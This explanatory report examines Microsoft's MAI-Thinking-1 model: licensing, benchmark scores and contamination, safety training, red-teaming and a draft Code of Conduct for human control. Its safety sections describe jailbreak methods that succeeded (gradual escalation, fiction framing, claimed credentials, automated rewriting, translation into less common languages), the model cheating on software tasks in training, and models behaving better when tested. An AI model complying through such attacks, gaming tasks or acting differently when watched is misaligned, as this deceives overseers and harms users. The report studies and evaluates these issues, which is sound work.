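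A company that uses an AI model can face a copyright claim if the model reproduces protected text or code in its answers. The company could also lose a tool it relies on if a court restricts the model. According to ComplexDiscovery, companies now routinely ask AI suppliers to document their training licences, keep records of where data came from, and cover customers' costs if someone sues over the model's output.

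The publication suggests asking whether the supplier will put its claims about data in the contract, whether it can produce evidence of its licences, and whether its promise to cover costs still applies after a customer trains the model further. The last question matters for MAI models because Microsoft encourages customers to adapt them.

The web crawl makes it doubtful that MAI-Thinking-1 would satisfy organisations whose rules forbid tools trained on unlicensed material, though ComplexDiscovery thought Microsoft's data claims might be enough for some of them. A strict rule of this kind would exclude most of the model's competitors, and would exclude MAI-Thinking-1 too unless Microsoft could show it had permission to use the crawled pages.

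For other buyers, a promise to cover copyright liability may be worth more than a description of the data. Microsoft (2023) made that promise for its Copilot products, telling customers that the liability was "ours to shoulder, not theirs". The promise predates the MAI models, so a customer renting one through Foundry would need to check that its own contract includes the same protection.

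## How good is MAI-Thinking-1?

By Microsoft's measurements, MAI-Thinking-1 is excellent at competition mathematics. It roughly matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one software benchmark but is well behind it on two others. In a blind comparison, raters slightly preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model. Almost all of this evidence comes from Microsoft, and no outside organisation appears to have published a score for the model by December 2026.

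### What the tests involve

Microsoft gave the most publicity to SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In each task, the model has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real project, and hidden tests check the result. The tasks resemble those in the model's agentic climb. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

The data company Scale AI created SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-Bench Verified, which uses only Python projects. Pro covers several programming languages and more often requires changes to many files. Scale built it partly because models had probably seen the older tests' code in training and because those tests left out vaguely described problems, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. When Pro came out, most top models were solving over 70% of Verified, but the best two on Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, solved only about 23% of it, according to Scale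 AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. On code from private companies, which the models couldn't have seen before, they solved 14.9% and 17.8%, respectively.

The other main tests are as follows:

| Test | What the model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Solve problems from an American high-school mathematics competition | 30 problems a year |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions at graduate level or above | 198 questions |
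| LiveCodeBench v6 | Write a program for a competition problem in one attempt, within time and memory limits | 1,055 problems |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported issues in Python projects | 500 tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix or extend projects in several languages | 731 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Use a command line for jobs such as debugging, data science and system administration | 89 tasks |

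Microsoft also used the February 2026 round of HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

### Microsoft's results

Microsoft AI ran most of the tests on its own model four times and averaged the results. It took rival models' scores from their developers' model cards and announcements, so any scores the developers had not published are missing. All figures are percentages.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K2.6 |
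|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 95.6 | – | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | – | – | – | 96.4 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 84.9 | – | – | – | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 91.3 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7 | – | – | – | 93.5 | 89.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 80.8 | 79.6 | – | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 53.4 | – | 57.7 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
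| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 67.9 | 66.7 |

The model's best results are in mathematics. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, or about 29 of the 30 problems, which is less than half a problem ahead of Sonnet 4.6. With scores this high, AIME can no longer separate good models. HMMT separates them better, and DeepSeek V4 scores ten points higher than MAI-Thinking-1 on it.

MAI-Thinking-1 does worst on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.4 completes about 67 of the 89 tasks and Microsoft's model about 41. Microsoft explains that it did not train the model on such terminal tasks. It also ignored the benchmark's time limits to avoid penalising the model for slow hardware, so the score may be somewhat too high.

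In the August version of its launch post, Microsoft AI claims "SOTA performance" (state of the art) in mathematics, knowledge and coding for a model of this size. Its own table contradicts this. The closest match in size, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active, and it scores higher on all seven tests for which both models have results. The technical report's more modest wording, "among the strongest models of similar size", is easier to defend. MAI-Thinking-1 does beat DeepSeek V3.2, a late-2025 model with a similar number of active parameters, on four of the five tests they share. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* calls MAI-Thinking-1 the size of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

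Microsoft itself also ran Sonnet 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, on a wider set of tests. This is a fairer comparison because the same team tested both models. MAI-Thinking-1 scored lower than Sonnet on eight of the thirteen non-safety tests, higher on three and the same on two. Sonnet led by four points on calling software tools, six on specialist medical questions, and five and six on two tests of long documents and long inputs.

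The largest gap between the two models was on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 69 and Sonnet 50. Microsoft trained its model with automatic checks for such instructions, including some from the research that produced IFBench, and this may explain part of the lead. On AdvancedIF, which uses an AI judge to grade responses to more complex instructions, Sonnet led 86 to 85.

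### Does it match Claude Opus 4.6?

Microsoft describes the two models as "toe-to-toe" on SWE-Bench Pro. Their scores differ by 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the 731 tasks. A different set of 731 similar tasks could easily move either score by three points, so it is fair to call this result a tie.

The tie with Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of the six models with a SWE-Bench Pro score in Microsoft's comparison. MAI-Thinking-1 came last, just below Opus 4.6. It also trails Opus 4.6 by 7.3 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 19.4 on Terminal-Bench, although the launch post says that it "matches leading models on key software engineering benchmarks".

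Software scores are also hard to compare because they depend on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes its actions to the test computer. Microsoft used a simple harness with the same two tools its model had used in training. Other developers chose harnesses that suited their own models. Some outside testers avoid this problem by giving every model the same harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, uses a plain command-line harness called Terminus-2.

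Scale also runs models under standard conditions. Wombatech, a website that tracks model scores and prices, lists Scale's result for Opus 4.6 as 51.9%, close to the 53.4% in Microsoft's table. It warns that developers' own scores can be 10 to 30 points higher than Scale's, but its examples compare different versions of a model, so some of that gap comes from improvements to the model. The choice of harness seems to matter little for Opus 4.6. How MAI-Thinking-1 would do in Scale's harness is unknown.

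Customers may also get slightly lower scores than Microsoft did. Microsoft let the model write up to 256,000 tokens per answer on the mathematics, science and competitive programming tests, but limits output to 64,000 in its Foundry catalogue. When Microsoft halved the test limit to 128,000, the AIME 2025 score fell to 95.0%, just below Sonnet's, while the other scores fell by less than a point or stayed the same. Microsoft published no results at 64,000.

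### The blind comparison with Sonnet 4.6

Benchmarks mostly test whether answers are correct, but people also care about clarity, tone and length. To measure these preferences, Microsoft AI had people compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied and managed the raters, who were native English speakers from general and professional backgrounds.

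The comparison used 1,276 English tasks, 30% of them conversations with several turns. Experts wrote some of the prompts, and others came from Microsoft's consumer Copilot logs. Open questions, brainstorming and advice, and writing each made up 13% to 14% of the tasks. The rest included summaries, planning, academic help and casual chat. Microsoft left out prompts that needed a coding environment or outside tools, so the results don't apply to software work, the main use it promotes for the model.

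For each task, a rater checked both answers for five kinds of problems, using a search engine to verify facts, and then rated which answer was better overall on a seven-point scale. Microsoft converted these ratings to numbers from −1.5 to 1.5. Positive numbers in the table are in MAI-Thinking-1's favour.

| Measure | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Won / tied / lost | 49% / 6% / 45% | 43% / 5% / 52% |
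| Overall preference | 0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Conciseness and relevance | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Style and tone | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Factuality | −0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Completeness | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Instruction following | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.04 ± 0.02 |

The average preference over Sonnet is about a seventh of one step on the scale. Microsoft doesn't define the ± figures, but they are probably 95% confidence intervals. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, the standard error for 1,276 independent tasks cannot exceed 1.5/√1,276, or 0.042, so ±0.06 is too large to be one standard error. If the figures are 95% intervals, the true preference plausibly lies between 0.01 and 0.13, which only just excludes zero.

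The count of wins is weaker evidence. Microsoft doesn't report how many judgements it collected per task. If it collected one per task, MAI-Thinking-1 won about 625 comparisons and lost about 574. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The loss to Opus 4.6, by about 664 to 549, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet because its answers were more concise and better written, and found no clear difference in accuracy, completeness or instruction following. Microsoft had trained the model for these strengths. Its style guide called for short introductions, answers that were easy to scan and no flattery, and AI judges rewarded the model for following it. The prompts used for style training also came partly from Copilot logs, as the test prompts did. This training was sensible for a model meant for users like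 Copilot's, but it gave MAI-Thinking-1 an advantage over Sonnet in the comparison.

Microsoft AI calls the raters "independent" on its product page. They worked for Surge, but Microsoft chose the prompts, designed the questions and analysed the answers. Microsoft advertised the win over Sonnet in its launch post, while the loss to Opus appears in the technical report. The raters did prefer MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 for everyday English requests without tools, but by a margin that most users would be unlikely to notice.

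### Leaked questions

A model can score well on a public test if it memorized the answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described that benchmark, which OpenAI released in 2024, as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Microsoft AI found in its experiments that adding data meant to improve coding also raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge. Developers often post copies of tests on GitHub, sometimes with solutions, so coding data can include test answers.

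To reduce leaks of test questions into its training data, Microsoft excluded Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, and removed text that closely matched test questions. It calls these methods "imperfect". It also deleted every pull request used in SWE-Bench Verified from its pull request collection. For the mathematics, science and competitive programming questions used in reinforcement learning, it looked for identical questions, then for similar wording, then similar meaning.

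The technical report doesn't mention removing the pull requests behind SWE-Bench Pro from the training data. Those tasks come from public projects, and Microsoft's GitHub data runs to June 2025, so the model may have trained on some of the solutions. There is no evidence that it did, and the general filter may have caught some of them. MAI-Thinking-1 ties with Opus 4.6 on Pro but clearly trails it on Verified. Leaked solutions could explain this difference if they helped on Pro and not on Verified, but so could rivals taking less care to remove Verified's solutions from their own training data.

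The mathematics results are easier to trust. The 2026 AIME and HMMT took place in February, after Microsoft had finished collecting web pages. Questions for reinforcement learning could be newer, but Microsoft checked those against its tests. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026, a difference of less than one problem, so memorization probably accounts for little of its mathematical ability. Microsoft published no similarly recent test of software engineering, and even LiveCodeBench v6 contains only problems released by April 2025.

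Practice on a particular type of question can also inflate a score without any leak. Microsoft's model scored 60% on MRCR, a test of finding and copying passages in a very long text, compared with 95% for the best models. A much smaller model scored over 90% after Microsoft trained it on 1,000 artificial examples of the same task. Microsoft saw no sign that such practice made a model better at anything else, so it left MRCR out of its main comparison. That was reasonable, but it also removed one of the model's worst results from the table.

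### Outside measurements and the competition

Independent tests would settle several of these questions, but *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* found none when it reviewed the launch. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) said on 8 June that the claims still needed neutral replication. The public preview has let outsiders test the model without special permission since August, but the testing company Artificial Analysis, Arena and Scale still appear not to have published scores for it.

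Epoch AI does not appear to have published a result either, although it has a suitable test. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that benchmark with its own harness on the 484 of 500 tasks it could confirm work on its machines. An Epoch AI result for MAI-Thinking-1 would show how much of the seven-point gap with Opus 4.6 comes from the harness.

Without such results, the model's place in June 2026 has to come from comparisons with models that outsiders had tested. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into Intelligence Index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June, has these scores:

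| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 |

MAI-Thinking-1 trailed DeepSeek V4 on all six tests that Microsoft lists for both. If Microsoft's figures are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, MAI-Thinking-1 would probably have scored below 51.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about ten points behind the leader. This estimate is rough because the index includes other tests. For comparison, GPT-5.2 led with 51 when Artificial Analysis introduced that version of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

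Microsoft's choice of rivals made MAI-Thinking-1 look closer to the best models than it was. Opus 4.6 was two releases behind by the time of Build, because lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), another copy of the ranking, had Opus 4.8 in first place on 31 May. Wombatech lists Opus 4.8 at 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro in Anthropic's own tests, more than 16 points above MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft nevertheless claims in its Foundry catalogue that the model "matches frontier-model performance" on that benchmark. In June it matched some well-known models there, but not the best one.

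By December the best models had improved much further. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Artificial Analysis has also replaced the tests in its index with harder ones, dropping GPQA Diamond and moving to Terminal-Bench 4.1, so Microsoft's June scores can't be converted into a position on the new ranking.

Microsoft has updated other models in its range faster than MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published on 17 November, compared the company's new coding models with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The reasoning model on its website was still MAI-Thinking-1.

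## How was MAI-Thinking-1 made safe, and how was that tested?

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. In the company's own tests, it did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of those tests were conversations, but Microsoft mainly promotes the model for software work, where it acts through tools. Microsoft published no results on dangerous capabilities, deception or awareness of being tested.

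### One reward for two kinds of failure

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1's helpfulness and safety specialist with reinforcement learning, as it did the other two specialists. Safety and usefulness can't be checked against an answer key, so the company combined several kinds of scoring. A reward model built from MAI-Base-1 predicted how human raters would score each answer. AI judges graded answers against written criteria, and software checked measurable requirements, such as word limits.

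The safety training used harmful prompts and borderline ones. The model should refuse a harmful prompt, or decline the unsafe part and help with the rest. It should answer a borderline prompt, which touches on a sensitive subject but has an acceptable answer. Hired writers, Microsoft's own testers and automated attack software supplied the harmful prompts.

AI judges scored each answer on whether it followed Microsoft's policies, engaged with the request as much as it should have, and had the right tone. For example, a reply to someone in distress should acknowledge the difficulty without moralising.

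Adding up the scores would have rewarded some unsafe answers. In a sample Microsoft audited, the reward model, which was trained on ratings of 1 to 5, gave 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's policies. Microsoft therefore gave any answer that broke policy the lowest possible reward, however well written it was, and gave other answers a weighted sum of their scores.

Microsoft did not publish the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose engagement has a weight of 0.5, style 0.2 and the reward model's score 0.3, with every score between 0 and 1. One user asks for a message that impersonates a bank to get someone's password. Another asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

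| Request | Answer | Engagement | Style | Reward model | Weighted sum | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank message | Writes it | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Fake bank message | Refuses with a lecture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Fake bank message | Declines, and explains how to spot such messages | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cleaning products | Refuses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
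| Cleaning products | Answers | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The gate gives the fake bank message no reward, because otherwise the message would score higher than the lecturing refusal and training would favour it. A refusal to answer the question about cleaning products breaks no policy, so it passes the gate, but it scores far below the useful answer.

Microsoft AI's launch post describes harmful compliance and needless refusal as defects in the same reward, weighted by the severity of the potential harm. The gate has roughly that effect, since an answer that breaches policy can never get a higher reward than a needless refusal. But if this climb compared attempts in groups as the others did, each answer was compared only with other answers to the same request. For the cleaning question, the two advantages would be +1 and −1 however large the gap between the rewards. The balance between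 caution and helpfulness would then depend heavily on how many prompts of each kind Microsoft used, which it doesn't report.

The same climb also trained the model to be honest, meaning that it should answer correctly when it knows and hedge when it doesn't. Confident correct answers earned the highest reward, and hesitant correct ones earned less. Declining to answer was neutral, and confident errors were penalized most. Some training questions rested on a false assumption, so the model had to learn not to answer as if it were true.

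### Microsoft's own safety tests

To evaluate the model, Microsoft AI had AI judges classify each test prompt by the policy it involved, its sensitivity, the user's goal and whether the user could have a good reason for asking. If the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning a request disguised to get past a model's refusals, the judges identified the underlying request. Another judge then wrote a specification of a proper answer, and Microsoft graded the model's reply against it.

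Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Sonnet 4.6 on two measures, the share of highly sensitive prompts it handled safely and the share of low-risk prompts it answered properly. There were eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- self-harm
- elections and politics
- hate
- cyber harm
- illegal content
- sexual content
- regulated goods

Microsoft reports that its model did better than Sonnet in five of the eight categories, with the largest gains in the first three. It counts a category as better if the model is "above and/or to the right" of Sonnet on the chart, so the model could be safer but less helpful in that category, or more helpful but less safe.

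The comparison also favours Microsoft's model because Microsoft's own policies defined what counted as a proper answer, and Microsoft had trained MAI-Thinking-1 to follow them. Anthropic trained Sonnet to follow different policies, so some of the answers counted as Sonnet's failures may be proper under Anthropic's policies. Microsoft also gave more weight to prompts that its model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This weighting helps Microsoft find weaknesses, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how often either model fails in ordinary use.

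Microsoft tested resistance to jailbreaks separately, using about 9,500 prompts made from 2,500 harmful scenarios. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Several changes combined, or a change of language | 17.6 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
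| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 32.3 |

Microsoft calls its model's attack success rate "low" and comparable with those of the two Claude models. The rates are comparable, but "low" fits only the simplest attacks, because adaptive ones succeeded more than a quarter of the time on all four models. The rivals' results reflect any safety filters their providers run around the model. Microsoft doesn't specify whether its own model had such filters. If it didn't, the comparison understates how well Microsoft's model did.

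MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet scored similarly on public tests. Both scored 88 on AIR-Bench, which covers harms listed in regulations and company policies. On CyberSecEval 4, which checks whether a model writes insecure code, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 63 to Sonnet's 62 when following instructions, and 63 to 56 when completing existing code. They also tied on two tests of factual honesty.

Microsoft used these evaluations to help decide which version it could release. Each candidate had to reach a minimum score on a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse than the last accepted version. Policy areas had their own scores, so a candidate could not offset a lower score in an area such as self-harm with gains elsewhere.

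Microsoft resets the minimum in each release cycle. It plots the versions it has trained by safety, needless refusals and general quality, finds the point where extra safety worsens the other two too much, and sets the minimum relative to that curve. Passing therefore shows that a version is safe compared with the others Microsoft was able to make, but not that it is safe enough for a particular use. The rule against getting worse keeps standards from falling, but this method alone would not lead Microsoft to hold back a whole generation of models.

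### Who attacked the model, and what they found

Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Microsoft AI's safety researchers and recruited outside annotators red-teamed MAI-Thinking-1 in 15 rounds during development. They tried more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas. Each scenario lasted 5 to 10 turns of conversation, because a model that refuses at first may comply later.

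The same few attacks kept working for different testers and on different versions of the model. They included starting with an innocent request and gradually escalating, presenting the request as fiction, and claiming professional credentials. Microsoft used these attacks as a checklist for collecting training prompts. Presenting requests as fiction was especially effective at drawing out self-harm content, so Microsoft built a set of examples around it for training and testing.

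Attack success in the highest-priority areas fell by about 22% overall between the first measurements and the final candidate. Microsoft reports reductions of about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety, and about 20% for attacks related to mental health. The overall figure is near the bottom of that range, so either the mental health attacks carried a lot of weight or other priority areas improved less. Microsoft gives no starting or final rates. If the reductions are relative, a 22% fall could mean a drop from 50% to 39% or from 10% to 7.8%.

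Microsoft also describes "independent" red teaming by its company-wide AI Red Team and unnamed outside vendors. The AI Red Team is independent of the model's developers but not of Microsoft. The testers focused on automated attacks, misuse of code, mental health and languages other than English.

They found two substantial weaknesses. First, the model was vulnerable to an automated method that keeps rewriting a prompt until the model complies. Microsoft used the same method to generate new training examples and reports a "large reduction" in successful attacks, but gives no figure. Second, in six less widely supported languages, the model provided content that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft translated successful English attacks into those languages for further training, which closed much of the gap, but it acknowledges that less common languages still need work. The base model's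 small share of non-English training text may have contributed to the problem.

### What Microsoft did not report

Microsoft states that structured tests of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". Such tests measure whether a model could give someone real help with, for example, making a biological weapon. The results on weapons prompts show how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

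In July 2023, Microsoft voluntarily committed to outside red teaming, including tests of dangerous capabilities, before releasing any "new and highly capable" foundation model it trained itself (Microsoft, 2023). It also promised to share summarised results with key stakeholders. Outside vendors tested MAI-Thinking-1, but the published work does not include tests of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft could argue that the commitment doesn't apply because the model was well behind the best ones already on sale and so added little danger. It has not made that argument publicly, and the argument would be harder to make for a stronger successor.

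Neither the safety sections of the technical report nor the model card gives results for deliberate deception. The honesty tests measure factual errors, not whether the model misleads people to achieve a goal. Microsoft also published nothing on whether the model can tell when someone is testing it. A model that can tell might behave better in tests than in use, which would make all the results above less reliable.

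The most relevant gap for customers is in testing agents, models that carry out tasks through tools, because the internal red teaming excluded tool use. Microsoft AI warns in the model's Foundry catalogue entry that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted outside content without human oversight or other controls. A coding agent handles such content when it reads web pages or strangers' bug reports, which can contain hidden instructions. Microsoft leaves the security of any connected tools to the company that connects them. It also doesn't report how often the finished model still cheats on software tasks, as it did during training.

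### Humanist Superintelligence

Microsoft presents its safety work as part of "Humanist Superintelligence", its goal of building very capable AI that stays under human control. Suleyman set this goal for his new team in November 2025. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". According to Fortune (2025), the name was meant to contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta.

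A month later, Suleyman went further, promising in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) not to continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us". To keep that promise, Microsoft would have to recognise such a system in time, and tests for dangerous capabilities and deception are among the obvious ways to do so.

For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft applied the principle to refusals as well as control. Microsoft argues in the launch post that a model also fails to serve people when it rejects legitimate requests "under the guise of safety".

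### The draft Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft turned the principle into draft rules and opened a six-week consultation (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reported that Suleyman described the draft as a constitution of sorts for future models and that it had been in development for five to six months.

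The Code creates a chain of command. It ranks first, followed by the policies of the "operator", the company that builds a product on the model, and then by the user's preferences. The fullest account of the other rules comes from Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a commentary for the consultancy Future Prep:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
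- It must not disguise its actions or hide information from human auditors.
- Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue past it without new permission.
- Text from tools, files, websites or other AI systems carries no authority by default.
- If the only way to complete a task is to violate the Code in a meaningful way, the model must fail the task.

A model may not set its own goals or widen a task beyond what the user or operator could reasonably want, according to 陆 (2026) in *微软为超级智能立规矩，强调“人比AI更重要”*, published by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that models may not imitate consciousness or encourage emotional dependence. It also reports that Microsoft is willing to give up some generality and autonomy to keep control.

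The draft appeared during a debate about whether AI companies should slow down. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan for doing so. Nadella then endorsed deliberate pacing and placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Huxiu. Suleyman was more guarded about the evaluators in *Microsoft AI chief*, an interview with Herrera (2026). He pointed out that nobody had settled who would be neutral enough or what the job would involve, and he declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. But he called for "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". For Microsoft, that could include the capability tests missing from its report on MAI-Thinking-1.

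Hennis's main criticism is that customers can't verify that a model follows the Code, so they should treat the Code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions and not as a safeguard. Microsoft describes it as a north star, not a guarantee of how its models perform today. Hennis also warns that an agent that abandons a job may be working as designed, and that service desk managers should know this in advance.

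The Code covers only MAI models, not the others that Microsoft hosts or uses. Someone using a Microsoft product may therefore get an answer from either an MAI model or an OpenAI model that the Code doesn't cover.

Huxiu reads the document as commercial strategy as well as a safety position. Banks and hospitals won't let agents work in their systems without permission limits, activity logs and a way to stop them, and Microsoft wants to sell those controls. The two motives are compatible, and the commercial one may keep Microsoft building reliable ways to stop agents even if safety becomes a less popular topic.

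### Does the June model follow these rules?

Microsoft did not train MAI-Thinking-1 on the Code. According to Hennis, the company was not yet using the draft to train any model in September and planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. The June model can still be compared with the draft because some of its training had similar aims.

| Rule in the draft Code | What Microsoft reported about MAI-Thinking-1 |
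|---|---|
| Obey the chain of command | Training on conflicting instructions from the platform, the developer and the user, with a set order of priority |
| Put safety ahead of completing the task | The safety gate, which gives any policy breach the lowest reward |
| Keep actions and reasoning open to people | A reward for reasoning in English, and AI monitors that looked for cheating during software training |
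| Stay within the task | Some tasks that discouraged needless use of tools, and measures against cheating |
| Give no authority to outside text | No results, and a warning about untrusted content |
| Accept correction and shutdown | No specific training or tests |

The evidence is good for the first two rules, which concern how a model answers requests, but indirect for openness. The reward for English was added in response to unstable training, and readable reasoning can still leave out what led to an answer.

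There is no published evidence that MAI-Thinking-1 follows the rule Microsoft emphasises most, which is that a model must accept being stopped. Microsoft could test this fairly easily by giving the model a long software task in an existing training environment, ordering it to stop halfway through, and checking whether it stops, carries on or tries to get around the order.

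## Do the text models lower what developers pay?

Microsoft's coding models were cheaper per token than the Claude model Microsoft compared them with, and their prices fell steeply between June and November 2026. But GitHub began charging Copilot users by the token on 1 June, the day before Build, and heavy users' bills rose. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic also had small models at similar prices.

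### A small model trained inside Copilot

MAI-Code-1-Flash activates 5 billion parameters for each token, about a seventh as many as MAI-Thinking-1. According to Microsoft AI's model card for the August successor to MAI-Code-1-Flash, that model started from a "compressed" version of MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training checkpoint. The card doesn't describe how the compression worked.

Microsoft then fine-tuned the checkpoint on examples of following instructions and using tools, trained it on about 2 million synthetic tasks of increasing difficulty, and finished with reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 practice environments. It trained the model in the harness that Copilot customers use, and also trained it to give short answers to simple requests.

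In that harness, the model solved 51.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 35.2%. The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing a model in Copilot, but less informative about other tools, because only Microsoft's model had trained in the harness. The Microsoft AI model card also lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the training data, so the model had trained on tasks very similar to those in the test, though not necessarily on the test tasks themselves.

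Microsoft's claim about token use needs more correction. In its launch post, Microsoft AI describes MAI-Code-1-Flash as "solving harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens" than Haiku. The 60% comes from SWE-Bench Verified, where both models had their highest pass rates of the four coding tests. The saving was 6% on SWE-Bench Pro, where both had their lowest, 11% on a multilingual test and 14% on terminal work.

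Based on the figures in Microsoft's August model card, MAI-Code-1-Flash used 48% fewer tokens than Haiku on SWE-Bench Verified, down from 60% in June. Haiku's average fell from 27,300 tokens per task to 20,900, and its pass rate rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. The figures for MAI-Code-1-Flash did not change, so its lead in pass rate fell from five points to under two. Microsoft does not explain why Haiku's figures changed.

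### Copilot starts charging by the token

Until the end of May, Copilot plans included a number of "premium requests". A quick question and a coding session lasting hours could cost the user the same. GitHub had been absorbing much of the difference, which it called "no longer sustainable" (GitHub, 2026). On 27 April, it announced that Copilot would move to usage-based pricing in June (Foley, 2026).

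Subscription prices have not changed, but each plan now includes a monthly allowance of credits worth one cent apiece. The $10 Pro plan includes $10 of credits a month and the $39 Pro+ plan includes $39. Every token a model reads or writes uses credits at that model's published rate. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, remain free. Customers on annual plans keep the old system until their plans expire.

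GitHub also ended the option to continue with a cheaper model after running out of premium requests. Users who run out now have to buy more credits or stop. This made a low-priced model much more useful, especially if Copilot's Auto setting could select it.

MAI-Code-1-Flash started in Visual Studio Code with about 10% of individual users. From 18 June, it was also available on the command line, in Visual Studio and in other editors (*MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces*, GitHub, 2026). Companies could use it from 26 June if their administrators switched it on (*MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, GitHub, 2026).

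### What a task costs

Copilot's current price list no longer includes MAI-Code-1-Flash, but its launch price can be calculated from its successor's. GitHub (2026) priced the August successor 73% lower, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so the original must have cost about $0.75 and $4.50. The Claude prices below come from GitHub's *How model pricing works*, and the price of MAI-Thinking-1 comes from IntuitionLabs, which cites Microsoft's Tech Community site.

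| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | About $0.75 | About $4.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| MAI-Thinking-1, on Foundry | From $2.00 | From $8.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 |

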